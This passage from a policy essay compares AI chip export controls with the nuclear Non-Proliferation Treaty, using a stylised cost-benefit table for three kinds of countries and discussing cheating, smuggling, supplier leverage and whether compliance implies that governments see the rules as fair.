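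Supplier pressure therefore predicts the responses better than the other explanations do, followed by the peaceful-use bargain. But the evidence is thin, because the responses to the 2026 rule are less than three weeks old and nearly all of them are public statements.

### Three stylised countries

Verdier's condition for joining the NPT, *a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*, also works for chips with its terms slightly redefined. Here *z* is what a state would gain from having unrestricted computing power instead of the amount the rules allow, and *c* is the cost of getting it another way, for example by building a chip industry, buying from another supplier or smuggling. The reward *a* might be investment or a larger quota, and the penalty *d* might be tariffs or the loss of future licences. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the condition.

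| Stylised country | *z* | *c* | *z* − *c* | *a* + *d* | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protected ally | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Accepts |
| Importer with no chip industry | 6 | 9 | −3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | Accepts for nothing |
| Rival able to build its own chips | 10 | 4 | 6 | 1 + 3 = 4 | Refuses |

The ally gains relatively little from unrestricted computing power because it expects to use the leading state's AI systems, so it accepts the limits by a margin of 1. If it began to doubt that the leading state would keep sharing those systems, *z* might rise to 6, making the right-hand side 3. The ally would then want a better offer or begin building its own supply. South Korea's interest in a bomb rose similarly when American troops left.

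The importer wants computing power more than the ally does, but it accepts the limits without any reward because the alternative is expensive. Strong demand for chips therefore does not by itself lead a government to refuse limits. If a second supplier begins to sell comparable chips and *c* falls from 9 to 2, the right-hand side rises to 4. If the penalty for refusing is 2, the leading state then has to add a reward of 2 to keep the importer inside the rules.

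At that point cheating also becomes a problem. The importer could accept the limits, collect the reward and secretly let a forbidden customer use its chips. In Verdier's formula for cheating, if inspectors miss half of all violations, the penalty for being caught must be at least 4 + 2 = 6. If they miss four-fifths, it must be at least 16 + 2 = 18. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, suggests that good detection is years away because the technical checks a treaty would need most, such as meters on the chips, are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to install them widely.

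The rival refuses because its own supply is worth more to it than everything on offer. Two more units of reward would change its mind, but the obvious reward is more chips, which the rules are meant to withhold. Denying the rival chips may also make it harder to persuade by encouraging investment in its own chip industry. If that lowered *c* from 4 to 2, the leading state would need 8 units of rewards and penalties instead of 6. Belfield's plan would at least let China regain access by complying, which the current American rules do not.

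### Where the comparison weakens

The importer in the table accepts limits on something it wants very much, which few NPT members had to do. Hymans attributes the treaty's success to how few leaders wanted nuclear weapons, and that explanation does not apply to computing power. A chip regime would have to rely on states that accept limits because they have no good alternative, and the number of such states could fall quickly.

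This difference depends partly on where the limits are set. For some years, a cap of 50,000 chips would not have affected a country with no AI data centres. If the limit applied only to the largest training projects, most governments would again be giving up something they did not expect to have. But a fixed cap becomes more restrictive as demand grows, and governments that plan ahead would anticipate this. Malaysia and the Gulf states were already planning at a scale where limits matter.

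Consent also plays a smaller part in the chip rules than in the NPT. A government that wanted a bomb could try to build one outside the NPT, so the treaty needed its promise to refrain. The chip rules need no such promise from importers, because the supplier can decline to export. Malaysia and Brazil did not have to ratify the 2026 rule for it to take effect. The United States does need other governments' consent for work it cannot easily do abroad itself, such as investigating local companies, checking who uses a data centre and stopping re-exports. It also needs the consent of the few other states that make the chips or the machines for producing them.

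Because no treaty promises access, countries in the limited group have no right to cite when the terms get worse. Iran, despite its disputes with inspectors, can still cite Article IV of the NPT, which its members jointly made permanent. The United States alone changed the chip rules in January 2025, May 2025 and November 2026. The lack of a promise is also a weakness for Washington, because a government that has received no lasting right in exchange for its cooperation has little reason to continue once it no longer needs American chips.

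The norm against nuclear weapons took years to develop, and there is no settled norm against owning AI chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI, and lists further objections to the analogy: AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies do most of the research, software is hard to detect, experts disagree about the dangers, and the technology changes fast. Unlike a ban on a weapon, limits on computing power could affect a country's hospitals, banks and universities.

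States can also get some of the benefits of chips without importing many. Gomes points out that anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and run smaller versions on ordinary servers. The cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the system behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Gomes adds that this helps states use AI but not train leading models of their own. Strict limits may also move activity out of inspectors' sight. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

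Finally, the NPT had two superpower sponsors. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what stability would mean. The current American rules are aimed at China, the second-largest owner of AI computing power. China has no reason to help enforce them and good reason to offer an alternative to any state that Washington turns away.

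### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Despite these differences, computing power is in some ways easier to control than nuclear material. It has fewer suppliers, the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and chips need replacing regularly. A supplier can therefore threaten to cut off access again with each generation of chips, whereas a country with its own enrichment plant no longer depends on foreign fuel. Belfield also notes that the IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to produce a model agreement on inspections. AI institutions have had little time by comparison.

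These advantages may not last. Ansari argues that hardware controls are practical only while a few companies make the chips, and that this period may end at about the time the technology for the controls is ready. Nuclear suppliers' conditions also worked less well once buyers had more suppliers to choose from, as Egypt's purchase of Russian reactors showed.

Hatz defends the comparison for a different reason. She finds that many authors use nuclear history to describe how AI rivalries differ from nuclear ones, to learn which policies failed, or to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be alike. *Chips for Peace*, a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz describes, adapts Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" in this way. Its members would regulate their own leading AI, share the benefits widely and jointly restrict supplies to states that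 did not join.

The suppliers' campaign of the 1970s is probably the most useful part of nuclear history for thinking about chips, because it resembled the American chip rules more than the treaty negotiations did. In both the campaign and the chip rules, a few exporters changed the terms on which dependent importers could buy something they already used. Italy's government ratified the NPT in those circumstances while its officials kept calling the treaty unequal, so compliance does not necessarily show approval.

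### Accepting a rule and thinking it fair

A government may comply because it thinks a rule is reasonable, because it wants something in exchange or because refusing would do it too much harm. Governments with different motives can make the same public statement. Johari said the American rule gave investors clear direction, while Anwar, from the same government, said he accepted it for lack of choice. Neither said the division of countries was fair.

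Fairness can mean several things. A rule might be fair because it treats like cases alike, which the exemption for American companies in Malaysia does not. It might be fair because the affected states helped write it, but none of the five newly listed countries did. Or it might be fair because its author gave reasons that others can examine. Washington cited the risk of diversion, but Johari asked for evidence and Brazilian journalists were still looking for an explanation. Belfield's agreement would be fairer in all three senses, since every member would follow the same standards and an international agency would decide who had met them.

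States can comply for a long time with a treaty they don't consider fair, as they have with the NPT. But a limit on chips would impose a loss every year on a government that wanted more of them, so resentment would matter more in practice.

A government's actions beyond the minimum are therefore better evidence of its attitude than its compliance. A government that accepts the reasons for a rule is more likely to spend its own money on enforcement and to keep the rule when it finds another supplier. Singapore's offer to help with checks is some evidence of this acceptance, although its request for access suggests it expected something in return. Malaysia's refusal to restrict Chinese investors suggests it would take up a good alternative.
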